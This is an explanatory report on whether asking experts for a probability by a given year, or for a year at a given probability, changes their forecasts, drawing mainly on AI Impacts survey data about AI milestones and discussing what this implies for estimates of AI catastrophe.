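# Does the Direction of a Question Change Expert Estimates of AI Catastrophe?

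## What experts are asked, and what it means to reverse a question

Expert estimates of AI catastrophe are the probabilities that researchers, forecasters and other specialists put on artificial intelligence causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. People in the field often call such a probability "p(doom)". A survey team can usually name a year and ask how likely the catastrophe is by then, or reverse the question by naming a probability and asking for the year. In randomised comparisons, AI researchers forecasting technical milestones, such as machines that can do every human task, give noticeably different answers to the two versions. Nobody appears to have run such a comparison on the date of a catastrophe, so the evidence there is indirect.

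Recent estimates differ in the outcome and the period they cover. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, an AI company, publicly backed a departing colleague's warning that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. The median was 25% among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked a much larger and less self-selected group, researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from advanced AI. Their median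 answer was 5% when the question had no deadline.

The estimates of 10%, 25% and 5% are not directly comparable because they answer different questions. Hubinger's figure is a minimum, covers the period to 2036, and counts only the death of all humans. The summit question covered the period to 2100, included disempowerment, and as worded did not require AI to be the cause. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The AI Impacts question named AI as the cause and set no end date.

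Some estimates can still be compared despite these differences. A later deadline or a broader outcome can only raise a probability or leave it unchanged, because everything that counted before still counts. So anyone who agrees with Hubinger must also give more than 10% to the other two questions. A researcher who answered 5% with no deadline cannot give more than 5% to extinction from AI by 2036, so that researcher and Hubinger disagree by more than the figures of 5% and 10% suggest. Hubinger and the median summit attendee may not disagree at all. Even identical numbers can mean different things. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, sees "at least a 10% chance" of extinction, but it gives no date. Someone could hold that view and still think the next ten years fairly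 safe.

### Who runs the surveys and who answers them

Most of the evidence on question direction comes from AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the group ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, it wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered, about 15% of those it reached. The invitation did not mention risk. AI Impacts' methods *FAQ* addresses the concern that researchers alarmed about AI were more likely to take part. Respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. This makes it unlikely that the most worried researchers produced the headline figure, though it doesn't rule out every bias in who replied. The *FAQ* lists the 2024 results as still to come, so the 2023 figures are the ones in use.

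ESPAI is valuable here because its designers randomly assigned respondents different versions of many questions. Apart from the version they saw, the groups differ only by chance, so a clear difference in their answers must come from the version. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), and they caution that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

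The Forecasting Research Institute has two other relevant projects. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in 2022, brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on shorter-range questions, to estimate threats to humanity and try to change one another's minds. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), begun in 2025, repeatedly surveys a panel of experts about what AI can do, how widely people adopt it and what effects it has.

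### One curve, read from either axis

A curve can show a person's belief about when something will happen. The horizontal axis shows years, and the vertical axis shows the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the event will have happened by each year. This curve, called a cumulative distribution, can rise or stay flat but never fall, because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050.

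An imaginary forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a robot will be able to do any household repair by 2030, a 30% chance by 2035, a 50% chance by 2042 and a 90% chance by 2080. Her curve plots these estimates with years along the bottom and probabilities up the side. A fixed-years question gives her a year, such as 2035, and she reads up to the curve and across to answer 30%. A fixed-probabilities question gives her a probability, such as 30%, and she reads across to the curve and down to answer 2035.

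Let T be the year in which the event happens, and let F(t) be the probability that T is no later than t. In a fixed-years question, the expert estimates F(t) for a given year t. In a fixed-probabilities question, she estimates the earliest t at which F(t) reaches a given probability p. Both questions concern the same F, so her answers must match if she has one settled curve in mind. Suppose she says that the probability by 2035 is 30%, but then says that it first reaches 30% in 2045. These answers conflict because the second implies that the probability by 2035 is below 30%.

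The summit organisers made this translation in their own write-up. In a short survey, they asked respondents for the year by which artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, would have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2033, and 73% of respondents named 2035 or earlier. The organisers also reported the second result as 73% of respondents giving AGI at least a 50% chance by 2035, which is equivalent. In the same survey, they asked about catastrophe in the opposite direction, supplying the year and asking for the probability.

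ESPAI participants gave only three pairs of year and probability for each milestone. Half of them saw fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half usually saw fixed horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone who answers 20%, 40% and 70% for those horizons hasn't stated a 50% year, but it lies between 20 and 50 years out. To estimate it, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a standard type of smooth curve, to each person's three points. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that this step and the later averaging of curves both require judgement calls. Any comparison between the two directions therefore depends partly on the fitting. In 2023, however, the estimated time until human-level AI differed by a factor of two between the directions, which is a large gap for the choice of curve alone to explain.

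### Conditional probability and coherence

Probabilities are coherent when they obey the rules of probability, so that no two of them contradict each other. The imaginary forecaster who said both "30% by 2035" and "30% only by 2045" was incoherent. A coherent person can still be badly wrong, and two coherent people can disagree completely. But checking for coherence can expose a problem without anyone having to wait for the event.

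A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another happens. An unconditional probability carries no such assumption. A recent study built assumptions into its questions by asking 272 experts to judge each of a list of AI risks under two scenarios, according to MIT Sloan. Assuming that companies continue on their current path, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Assuming that society adopts pragmatic safeguards over five years, they still rated 5 of the 24 risk categories more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe (University of Queensland, 2026). "Catastrophe" in this study is much broader than extinction and includes physical, financial and societal harm, so these figures shouldn't be compared with Hubinger's.

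Neither scenario yields an overall risk. For that, one also needs the chance of each scenario. Write C for the catastrophe and M for the adoption of the safeguards. Then

P(C) = P(C given M) × P(M) + P(C given not M) × P(not M).

In an invented example, the risk is 10% with safeguards and 20% without them, and safeguards have a 40% chance of adoption. The overall risk is then 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60, or 16%. The overall figure always lies between the two conditional ones, so a respondent who gave 10% and 20% for the two scenarios and 30% overall would have incoherent estimates, however likely they thought adoption was.

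### Three reversals, and changes that are not reversals

Research on question direction covers three reversals. The first swaps the year and the probability, as above. The second changes where people start their reasoning. In forward reasoning, they start from the present and work out what may follow, while in backward reasoning, they assume the outcome and work out how it came about. The third replaces a conditional question with an unconditional one, so respondents who have judged the risk given some development, such as the arrival of human-level AI, then judge the risk overall.

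The test for coherence depends on how the question is reversed. Swapping the year and the probability doesn't change the underlying belief, so the answers must match. Forward and backward reasoning should also lead to the same probability, but a mismatch there is a milder warning sign, because a person who works backward from a disaster may think of a route to it that he had overlooked. Conditional and unconditional questions concern different quantities, so answers of 20% and 16% can both be right, and the respondent is incoherent only if the answers violate the formula.

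Many other changes in wording move answers without reversing the question. ESPAI, for example, asked some researchers when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI). It asked others when every *occupation* would be fully automatable (full automation of labor, or FAOL). The combined 2023 forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL. The two milestones sound nearly equivalent, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the 69-year gap. The questions differ mainly in the event that respondents had to date. But only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the FAOL question came after a series of questions about particular jobs. The gap therefore can't be attributed to any one of these three differences.

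Slanted wording is also a separate issue from a question's direction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that ESPAI may lean towards an alarmist perspective. Whether or not it does, survey designers using more neutral wording would still have to choose between giving experts a year and asking for a probability, or giving a probability and asking for a year.

Even the cleanest test of direction, in ESPAI, changes more than the direction. One group read "10 years, 20 years, 50 years" and gave probabilities, while the other read "10%, 50%, 90%" and gave years. Respondents may treat the numbers they are shown as hints about what a sensible answer looks like. This seems hard to avoid entirely, because each version has to supply either years or probabilities.

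### Why catastrophe is the hard case

Researchers can test forecasts of a milestone by waiting for the date and seeing which version of the question produced more accurate estimates. They can't test forecasts of a catastrophe this way. If people are still here in 2036, that will barely count against a forecast of 10%, which gave that outcome a 90% chance, and if humanity has died out, no one will be left to check. Forecasters also have no past cases to count, because no such catastrophe has happened before.

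The estimates are also rough. Scribner reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". The same article gives the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99% and says that Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. If Hinton is right, many respondents have no finished probability curve to read from in either direction, and they work out part of the answer when asked. The direction of the question would probably then matter more for catastrophe than for milestones, but this is a guess that the surveys have not tested.

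Timing questions also work differently for catastrophe than for milestones. Most people who forecast a milestone expect it to happen eventually, so their curve climbs towards 100% and they can give a year for every probability. A forecaster's curve for catastrophe might pass 3% in 2030 and 10% in 2050, then level off permanently at 15%. Asked for the year by which the risk reaches 50%, this forecaster can only answer "never". The gamma distributions that work for ESPAI's milestones would misrepresent this view, because they always approach 100%. To reverse a catastrophe question, a survey team would have to offer small probabilities, perhaps 1%, 5% and 10%, and allow "never" as an answer.

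Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes estimates of 10% and 20% reaching lawmakers and investors, with Senator Bernie Sanders calling colleagues to a briefing on AI's dangers. The study of 272 experts produced figures of more than 10%, and Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group behind it, said people would treat risks at that level as intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. If the threshold for an intolerable risk were 10%, even a small effect from the direction of a question could matter, because an expert who answered 12% to one version and 8% to the other would be above the threshold in the first case and below it in the second.

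## Probability by a given year, or year for a given probability: what the AI surveys found

AI Impacts has published timing results from three rounds of ESPAI. In each round, researchers who gave probabilities for set years expected human-level AI later than researchers who gave years for set probabilities. In 2023, the first group's combined forecast gave even odds of HLMI within 34 years, and the second group's gave even odds within 17 years. These results concern milestones, and none of them covers the date of a catastrophe.

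### How AI Impacts ran the comparison

Each researcher answered every timing question in the same randomly assigned direction, whether the question was about HLMI, an occupation or a narrow task such as folding laundry. Grace and colleagues chose this design to avoid confusing people. Nobody answered the same question both ways, so the data can't show that any individual was inconsistent, only that two groups who should hold much the same views gave answers inconsistent with each other.

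In the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire, the two versions of the HLMI question differed in little besides direction. One version read "How many years until you expect" a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI existing, and the other was worded "How likely is it that HLMI exists" in 10, 20 and 40 years. The last horizon for the other milestones was 50 years. The 40-year horizon entered the HLMI question by mistake in 2016, and the team kept it so that later rounds would stay comparable.

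The headline figures of 17 and 34 years come from fitted curves, but the raw answers can be compared without fitting wherever the median answer to one set of questions matches a value asked about in the other. For example, if the median date for even odds is 20 years away among researchers who give years, then half of them think the event is at least 50% likely within 20 years. If the other group holds the same views, half of its members should answer 50% or more when asked about 20 years, so their median should also be 50%. Adamczewski relies on the same property when he pools whole curves, where taking the median of the years or of the probabilities gives the same result.

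Averages lack this property, and a single extreme answer can distort an average of years. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years in the 2023 data, so one such answer among a hundred raises the mean to about a million years. The mean time until a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was roughly 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

### The 2016 round

The first ESPAI surveyed 352 researchers who had all published at one of two leading machine learning conferences. Among those asked for years, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 40 years away, while those asked for probabilities put the chance of HLMI within 40 years at 30%. The team had already seen the same pattern in trial runs on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, so it isn't limited to people who work on AI.

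AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) also gives the raw medians for several occupations. The table below shows every point at which the two question directions can be compared directly, for these occupations as well as for FAOL and HLMI.

| Milestone | Years ahead | Probability at that date, from researchers who gave years | Median from researchers who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
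| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| A job the respondent expected to be among the last automated | 50 | 10% | 3.5% |
| FAOL | 50 | 10% | 3% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |

The researchers who gave probabilities were less confident than those who gave years at eight of the nine points, and equally confident at the ninth. The widest gap was over whether machines could replace AI researchers, the respondents' own job, within 50 years. Those who gave years thought this as likely as not, while those who gave probabilities put the chance at 10%.

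The results are less consistent for the 32 narrow tasks in the same survey. For 17 of them, one group reached even odds at a date for which the other group also gave a probability. The second group's median was below 50% for eight of these tasks, exactly 50% for six and above 50% for three (transcribing speech, assembling Lego and producing a convincing new Taylor Swift song). So for tasks that researchers expected within a decade or so, the usual effect at even odds is weak and sometimes reversed.

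The difference is much clearer at the 90% mark, where the two directions can be compared for 16 tasks, though not all the same ones as before. On 14 of them, the researchers who gave probabilities put the chance below 90%. In one stark case, telephone banking, researchers who gave years were 90% sure that a machine could match human operators within 10 years, while those who gave probabilities put the chance at 40%. Some of the exceptions may be noise, since only a few dozen people answered about each task and they were split between the directions. But *Chance date bias*, the short AI Impacts page that gives the effect its name, describes the curves from people who gave probabilities as "a little flatter", which fits the general pattern. A flatter curve can start level with a steeper one and still end up well below it later.

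*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a regression on the 2016 HLMI forecasts that controlled for gender, citations, seniority and the region where each researcher had studied. Researchers who gave years predicted a 50% chance of HLMI in about 29% fewer years than those who gave probabilities (a coefficient of −0.34 on the logarithm of the number of years, p = 0.044). The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 1% to 49% fewer years, so the size of the effect was very uncertain.

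Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, objected that no statistical analysis supported the claimed difference. The regression is such an analysis, but a p-value of 0.044 from one survey is weak evidence. The case is stronger now because later samples showed the same effect.

### The gap in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the experiment in 2022 with a new sample of 738 researchers. Grace (2022) reported that the combined HLMI forecast reached 50% after 29 years among those who gave years and after 46 years among those who gave probabilities. In 2023 the figures were 17 years (875 researchers) and 34 years (837 researchers), and chance is unlikely to explain a doubling between groups that large.

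Over a year that included the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast for HLMI moved about 12 years closer in both versions of the question, from 29 years away to 17 when researchers gave years and from 46 to 34 when they gave probabilities. This suggests that ESPAI can be used to follow opinion over time, provided that the mix of directions stays the same. If AI Impacts had collected only years in 2022 and only probabilities in 2023, HLMI would have appeared to move further away, from 29 years to 34. With the directions reversed, it would have appeared to move much closer, from 46 years to 17. The 13-year drop in the combined forecast that drew attention in 2023, from 2060 to 2047, was smaller than the 17-year gap between directions in that year's survey.

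Adamczewski's report gives the raw 2023 medians for both versions of the human-level question:

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Last horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years | 10% | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| FAOL | 40 years | 70 years | 100 years | 0% | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

*The first three columns are from researchers who gave years, and the last three from researchers who gave probabilities.*

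For HLMI, the two question directions can be compared at a fixed date or at a fixed probability. At 20 years, the median probability was 50% for the group asked to name a year and 30% for the group asked to name a probability. At a 50% chance, the medians were 20 years for the first group and 40 for the second. This second comparison is possible only because the questionnaire mistakenly included a 40-year horizon, where the median happened to be exactly 50%. The groups can also be compared at a 10% chance, which the first put 5 years away and the second 10. The raw medians in years therefore differ by a factor of two at both 10% and 50%, as the fitted forecasts do at 50%, so the gamma curves did not produce the gap.

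The FAOL answers differ in the same direction as the HLMI answers, but they are less useful for estimating the size of the effect. Researchers who gave years put a 10% chance of FAOL 40 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 50 years away, a much smaller ratio than for HLMI. The groups can't be compared at 50%, because the first group reached it at 70 years and the second was still at 10% at its last horizon, 50 years. A straight line between the first group's points at 40 and 70 years gives a rough estimate of about 23% at 50 years, compared with the second group's 10%.

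The two groups differed widely even on a more ordinary milestone, when machines could do the job of a retail salesperson. The median researcher asked about 2043 gave a 50% chance. Adamczewski points out that about 85% of the researchers who gave years put the 50% mark at 2043 or earlier. The split was more uneven for 2073, when the median probability was 90% but fewer than 15% of the researchers who gave years thought it would take that long to reach 90%. A few eccentric respondents can't explain the gap, because a typical answer in one group was an outlier in the other.

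Some researchers seem to have misread the fixed-years question as an instruction to divide 100% among the three horizons. A person who did this and expected the milestone soon might write 50%, 30% and 20%, which would reveal the mistake because cumulative probabilities can't fall. Someone who expected it later might write 20%, 30% and 50%, which looks like a valid but rather late cumulative forecast. Grace and colleagues removed answers that added up to 100% only when the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere, which applied to 67 people in 2023. Other misread answers may have remained and made the fixed-years forecasts later. But only 555 of the 17,793 sets of answers had falling probabilities, so the misreading was probably too rare to account for a doubling.

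Individual researchers also differ from one another far more than the two question directions do. Among those asked for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50 years. Among those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% ran from 4% to 75%. Adamczewski notes that a purist might not call all of this disagreement, because answers that depend so heavily on wording may mean that expert opinion is "undefined or unstable". That goes a bit far for HLMI, because a factor of two is a serious distortion but too small to explain a range of 7 to 50 years.

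### Two surveys outside the ESPAI series

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019 and analysed forecasts from 296 of them. Two of the team had worked on the 2016 ESPAI, so this wasn't an entirely independent check, but most of the respondents were new. The milestone was also easier, requiring machines to be collectively able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Each respondent saw the question in one direction.

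The effect was larger than in 2016. In a regression on the date at which each person reached even odds, those who gave years had timelines 57% shorter than those who gave probabilities. For example, if someone who gave probabilities reached even odds in 40 years, a similar person who gave years would reach them in about 17. In a model with only demographic factors, Zhang and colleagues found that researchers who had studied in Asia had timelines 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America. When they added features of the survey, the direction of the question was the only significant predictor.

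The researchers also kept the question's direction constant when they tested whether opinions had changed since 2016. They went back to that year's respondents and analysed 49 who had been asked in the same direction both times. The year by which the group gave even odds of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant in so small a group, but a switch of direction can't have caused it.

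Surveys without this precaution are hard to compare. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked attendees at three AI conferences how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of various levels of automation, but did not ask for probabilities by set years. The median answer for a 50% chance that AI systems could collectively do 90% of human tasks as well as a typical human was 25 years, or about 2043. A year later, Zhang and colleagues pooled answers from both directions and got 2060 for a similar milestone. Question direction could explain much of that difference, but the samples also differed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recruited partly at a conference on human-level AI, whose attendees expected faster progress.

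AI Impacts faced the same problem in 2016, because earlier surveys had generally asked for years. To compare its HLMI result with those surveys, the team used only the answers from respondents who had given years. Their median of 2057 was still later than the 2035 to 2050 range of the older surveys. AI Impacts had also adopted a stricter definition of HLMI, which may explain some of the difference.

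The most recent survey to use both directions is *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025). In May 2024, it asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel things from its own point of view. People can try to date this development, although it is neither a catastrophe nor a capability like driving a truck. One version of the question gave the years 2024, 2034 and 2100 and asked for probabilities, while the other gave probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked for years.

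The median AI researcher who gave years put a 90% chance at 2100, while the median researcher who gave probabilities put the chance by 2100 at 70%. The gap was wider among the public. Those who gave years put a 90% chance at 2075, while those who gave probabilities put the chance by 2100 at only 60%. So far, these results resemble ESPAI's.

AI researchers who were asked for years gave 2030 for a 10% chance and 2050 for a 50% chance, which implies 18% by 2034 if probability rises in a straight line between those points. Researchers who were asked for probabilities gave 25% for 2034, so their near-term estimates were, if anything, slightly higher. Dreksler and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the dates at which the curves reached 50%. They found no significant difference between the two question directions (p = 0.882). The two samples totaled about 1,400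 people, so the comparison would probably have detected a doubling like the one in ESPAI.

Some of the gap at 2100 may also come from the answer options rather than the direction of the question. People who gave years could not choose "never", and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made their forecasts earlier and less reliable. The warning seems justified, because on a separate question at least half of the public put a chance of 25% or more on AI *never* having subjective experience. For anyone who believes that, there is no year by which the chance reaches 90%, yet half of the sample had to name one. ESPAI respondents could type "never" in the same situation, so this flaw doesn't explain the HLMI result.

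The subjective-experience survey is the best reason to doubt that asking for a year instead of a probability always produces earlier forecasts. In both that survey and the 2016 task data, the groups' estimates were closer together at 50% probability than at 90%. The HLMI gap at 50% has appeared in four samples of machine learning researchers, but it would be rash to apply a factor of two from those samples to another event.

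### The larger gap between tasks and occupations

Answers to the ESPAI questions depended more on whether the question asked about HLMI or FAOL than on its direction. In the combined 2023 forecasts, FAOL reaches even odds about 70 years after HLMI, roughly four times the gap between the two directions for HLMI. The gap between HLMI and FAOL was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. It also appears in both directions of the 2023 raw answers. Researchers who gave years put even odds 20 years away for HLMI and 70 for FAOL, and those who gave probabilities put the chance within 20 years at 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

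It is odd that respondents expect HLMI decades before full automation. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it's hard to see which occupation they still couldn't do. AI Impacts has argued that HLMI cannot logically come before full automation.

In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues suggested that the two differences in set-up might matter: the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted, and the FAOL question followed a series about particular jobs. They also suggested that respondents may have misread the questions, either by taking occupations, but not tasks, to include physical work, or by answering the FAOL question as if it required employers to adopt the machines. The instructions said to consider only whether automation was feasible.

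Expected disruption to science can't explain much of the gap by itself. To lower a 30% chance within 20 years to 2%, researchers would have to think it more than 90% likely that a disruption would block automation in that time. The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Respondents to the FAOL questions first dated four named jobs and then a job of their own choosing that they expected to be among the last automated. After picturing such a job, they may well have been less inclined to name an early date for all jobs. But in 2016 the effect appeared before the final question. Researchers who gave years expected machines to replace AI researchers in 50 years but to do every task, presumably including AI research, in 40. So the word "occupation" may matter as well as the order. Separating the two would require a version of the survey that changes one feature at a time, and AI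 Impacts has not published one.

The event in the question can therefore matter more than the direction, and the two effects can add up. One reader might see only that researchers give even odds of HLMI in 20 years, and another only that they give a 10% chance of full automation within 50 years. The two readers could form opposite impressions of what the same profession thought in the same month.

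### No matching question about catastrophe

Every ESPAI question about catastrophe has asked for a probability, never for the year by which the risk reaches 1%, 5% or any other level. In 2016 the team asked how likely it was that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) added two questions that named extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the 2023 team added a third. The other surveys described here do not report a year for a given level of risk either. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, asked for dates for human-level AI, but only for probabilities for its long-run outcome.

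The third extinction question comes closest to a timing question, because it has a deadline. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asks for the probability that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment "within the next 100 years". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%, compared with 5% and 16.2% for the version with no deadline. Different researchers answered the two versions, so the matching medians don't show that individuals saw almost no risk after the first century. Some may have paid little attention to the deadline.

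The median of 5% implies an answer to the reversed question. At least half of the 655 researchers who saw the deadline put the risk by 2123 at 5% or more. If researchers have settled views, at least half of a similar group should name 2123 or earlier when asked for the year by which the risk reaches 5%. Judging by the HLMI answers, they might name a considerably earlier year. But that pattern may not carry over, because most researchers expect HLMI to arrive, while the risk may never rise much above 5%. AI Impacts has not asked the reversed question about the risk.

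## Why the two timing questions get different answers, and which has been more accurate

Psychologists can explain part of the difference between the two timing questions. When people name the years themselves, they tend to give too narrow a range, which makes their probability curves too steep. That fits the answers on many narrow AI tasks. It doesn't explain why researchers who gave years expected HLMI sooner at every level of probability, and nobody has a well-tested explanation for that. As for accuracy, experiments outside AI slightly favour supplying a value and asking for its probability. The most striking AI milestones so far favour whichever version produced earlier dates, but mainly because they came sooner than almost everyone expected. None of this research concerns the date of a catastrophe.

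### A steeper curve or an earlier one

Suppose two groups give even odds of an event happening by the same year, but one group's probability curve is steeper. That group will give lower probabilities than the other before that year and higher ones after it, so the curves cross in that year. If the curves have the same shape but one is shifted earlier, the earlier curve will lie above the other at every date.

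In 2023, researchers who were asked for years predicted HLMI earlier than those who were asked for probabilities. Interpolating linearly between the first group's median answers gives a rough probability for each date the second group was asked about.

| Years ahead | Rough probability from researchers who gave years | Median from researchers who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 10% |
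| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | 77% | 50% |

In the 2024 survey on AI and subjective experience, the curves from the two questions cross instead. The 2016 ESPAI results for narrow tasks look more like those curves than like the HLMI results, and the gap is clearest at 90%. A full account therefore has to explain both why asking for years makes the curves steeper and why it made the HLMI forecast earlier.

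### Ranges that people name themselves are too narrow

The years that a person gives for 10% and 90% form a range that should contain the true date with 80% probability. People usually make such ranges too narrow. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked people for facts such as the year of the first hot air balloon flight, and found that their ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. Asking people for ranges they are nearly certain of doesn't seem to help much. Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken (2004), in *Better Sure than Safe?*, describe an earlier study in which student programmers gave ranges that they were 98% sure would contain the time their tasks took, but only 60% of the actual times fell inside.

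People's probability judgments are better calibrated when someone else supplies the range. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, explain this with a model of how people use memory. Someone estimating the population of Burma might recall the populations of a few other Asian countries and treat them as representative of the continent. If the question gives a range, such as 25 to 60 million, the person reports the share of those populations that fall inside it as the probability that Burma's does. With a small sample this share will be imprecise, but about right on average.

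If he has to produce a range, he reports the spread of the countries he remembers. When he remembers only a few, they usually vary less than the full set of countries does, and their centre is usually off. With four remembered values from a bell-shaped distribution, a range meant to contain half of all cases contains 39% of them if its centre is right, and about 34% once errors in the centre are included. Hansson and colleagues also simulated the process with real population figures. When the simulated person remembered three countries, the ranges that should always have contained the answer did so about half the time.

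They then tested the model on 40 students. Half produced ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries, at confidence levels of 50%, 75% and 100%. The other half saw those same ranges and judged the probability that each contained the true figure. The students who produced the ranges were significantly more overconfident (p = 0.004). When the judges later produced ranges of their own, they became more overconfident too, so the result didn't depend on one group having more careful people. The model had predicted almost no overconfidence among the judges, but they were overconfident by about 10 percentage points. However, *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two further experiments in which overconfidence again nearly disappeared when people judged ranges instead of producing them.

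An AI researcher can't remember previous arrivals of HLMI, but she might draw on a few earlier technologies or imagined routes to it. If she does, naive sampling predicts that her curve will be too steep when she gives years. It also predicts hardly any gap between the groups at even odds, because about as many people will think of examples that lean early as late, so the median answer will barely move. The model can therefore account for the gap at 90% on narrow tasks and on subjective experience, but it fails for HLMI, most obviously at the low end. A steeper curve should have put the 10% mark later among researchers who gave years, but they put it earlier, at 5 years instead of 10.

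### When the percentage in the question hardly registers

People may also pay little attention to the percentage they see. Langnickel and Zeisberger (2016), in *Do we measure overconfidence?*, asked for ranges at different confidence levels and found that the level made no difference to how confident people felt about their ranges. If a researcher treats "a 90% chance" as little more than "fairly sure", she will give too early a year for it, and if she treats "a 10% chance" as little more than "unlikely", she will probably give too late a year for that. Both errors again make the curve steeper.

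This inattention can't be total, because the students in the population experiment widened their ranges when asked for higher confidence, and ESPAI respondents, who saw 10%, 50% and 90% together, spread their answers over decades. Seeing several percentages together probably makes the differences between them harder to ignore.

Inattention could make the whole forecast earlier if people read the 50% question as a request for the single most likely year. HLMI can't arrive in the past but could arrive far later than expected, so most people's forecasts have a long late tail, which puts the most likely year before the year when the chance reaches 50%. For example, researchers who gave probabilities in 2023 had medians of 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years, and a gamma distribution that passes through those points peaks about 17 years away. That is close to the 20 years that researchers who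 gave years estimated for a 50% chance.

The match is suggestive, but one calculation shouldn't persuade anyone. The survey on subjective experience counts against the idea, because forecasts there also had a long late tail, yet answers to the two versions still agreed on the 50% year. A survey team could test the idea directly by asking respondents for both the most likely year and the 50% year, and checking whether they treat the two as the same.

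### Hints from the numbers on offer

In 2005 the decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed that people tend to shift their probabilities towards an even split across whatever categories a question offers, a bias called partition dependence. The HLMI question's horizons of 10, 20 and 40 years divide the future into four periods: the next decade, the decade after it, the following 20 years and everything later. An even split puts 25% in each, which gives cumulative probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%. A pull towards these values lowers high probabilities and raises low ones, which flattens the curve. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, should have a similar effect, because a respondent who sees horizons of up to 40 years may infer that the event belongs around the middle of that period.

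The researchers who gave years for HLMI implied probabilities of about 23%, 50% and 77% for the three horizons, which is almost exactly an even split. If partition dependence were the only cause of the difference between the groups, the researchers who gave probabilities should have answered with nearly the same numbers, but they answered 10%, 30% and 50%. The FAOL answers are also hard to explain by partition dependence. Most researchers considered FAOL very unlikely within 50 years, so a pull toward an even split should have raised the probabilities that people gave, but these were lower than the probabilities implied by the researchers who gave years.

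Partition dependence better explains the answers about subjective experience, where the years 2024, 2034 and 2100 also created four periods. The median researcher's probability was slightly higher for 2034 and lower for 2100 than in the other version. Both differences are in the predicted direction, although the 70% given for 2100 went slightly below the even-split figure of 75%.

Careless answers also affect averages differently on the two answer scales. A probability can't exceed 100%, so someone who should say 90% can err upwards by only 10 points but downwards by 90. Careless answers therefore lower the average near the top of the scale and raise it near the bottom. Years have a floor but no ceiling, so careless answers tend to make the average date later, whereas asking for years about HLMI produced earlier dates. These distortions largely don't affect medians, and the HLMI gap is just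 as large in the medians.

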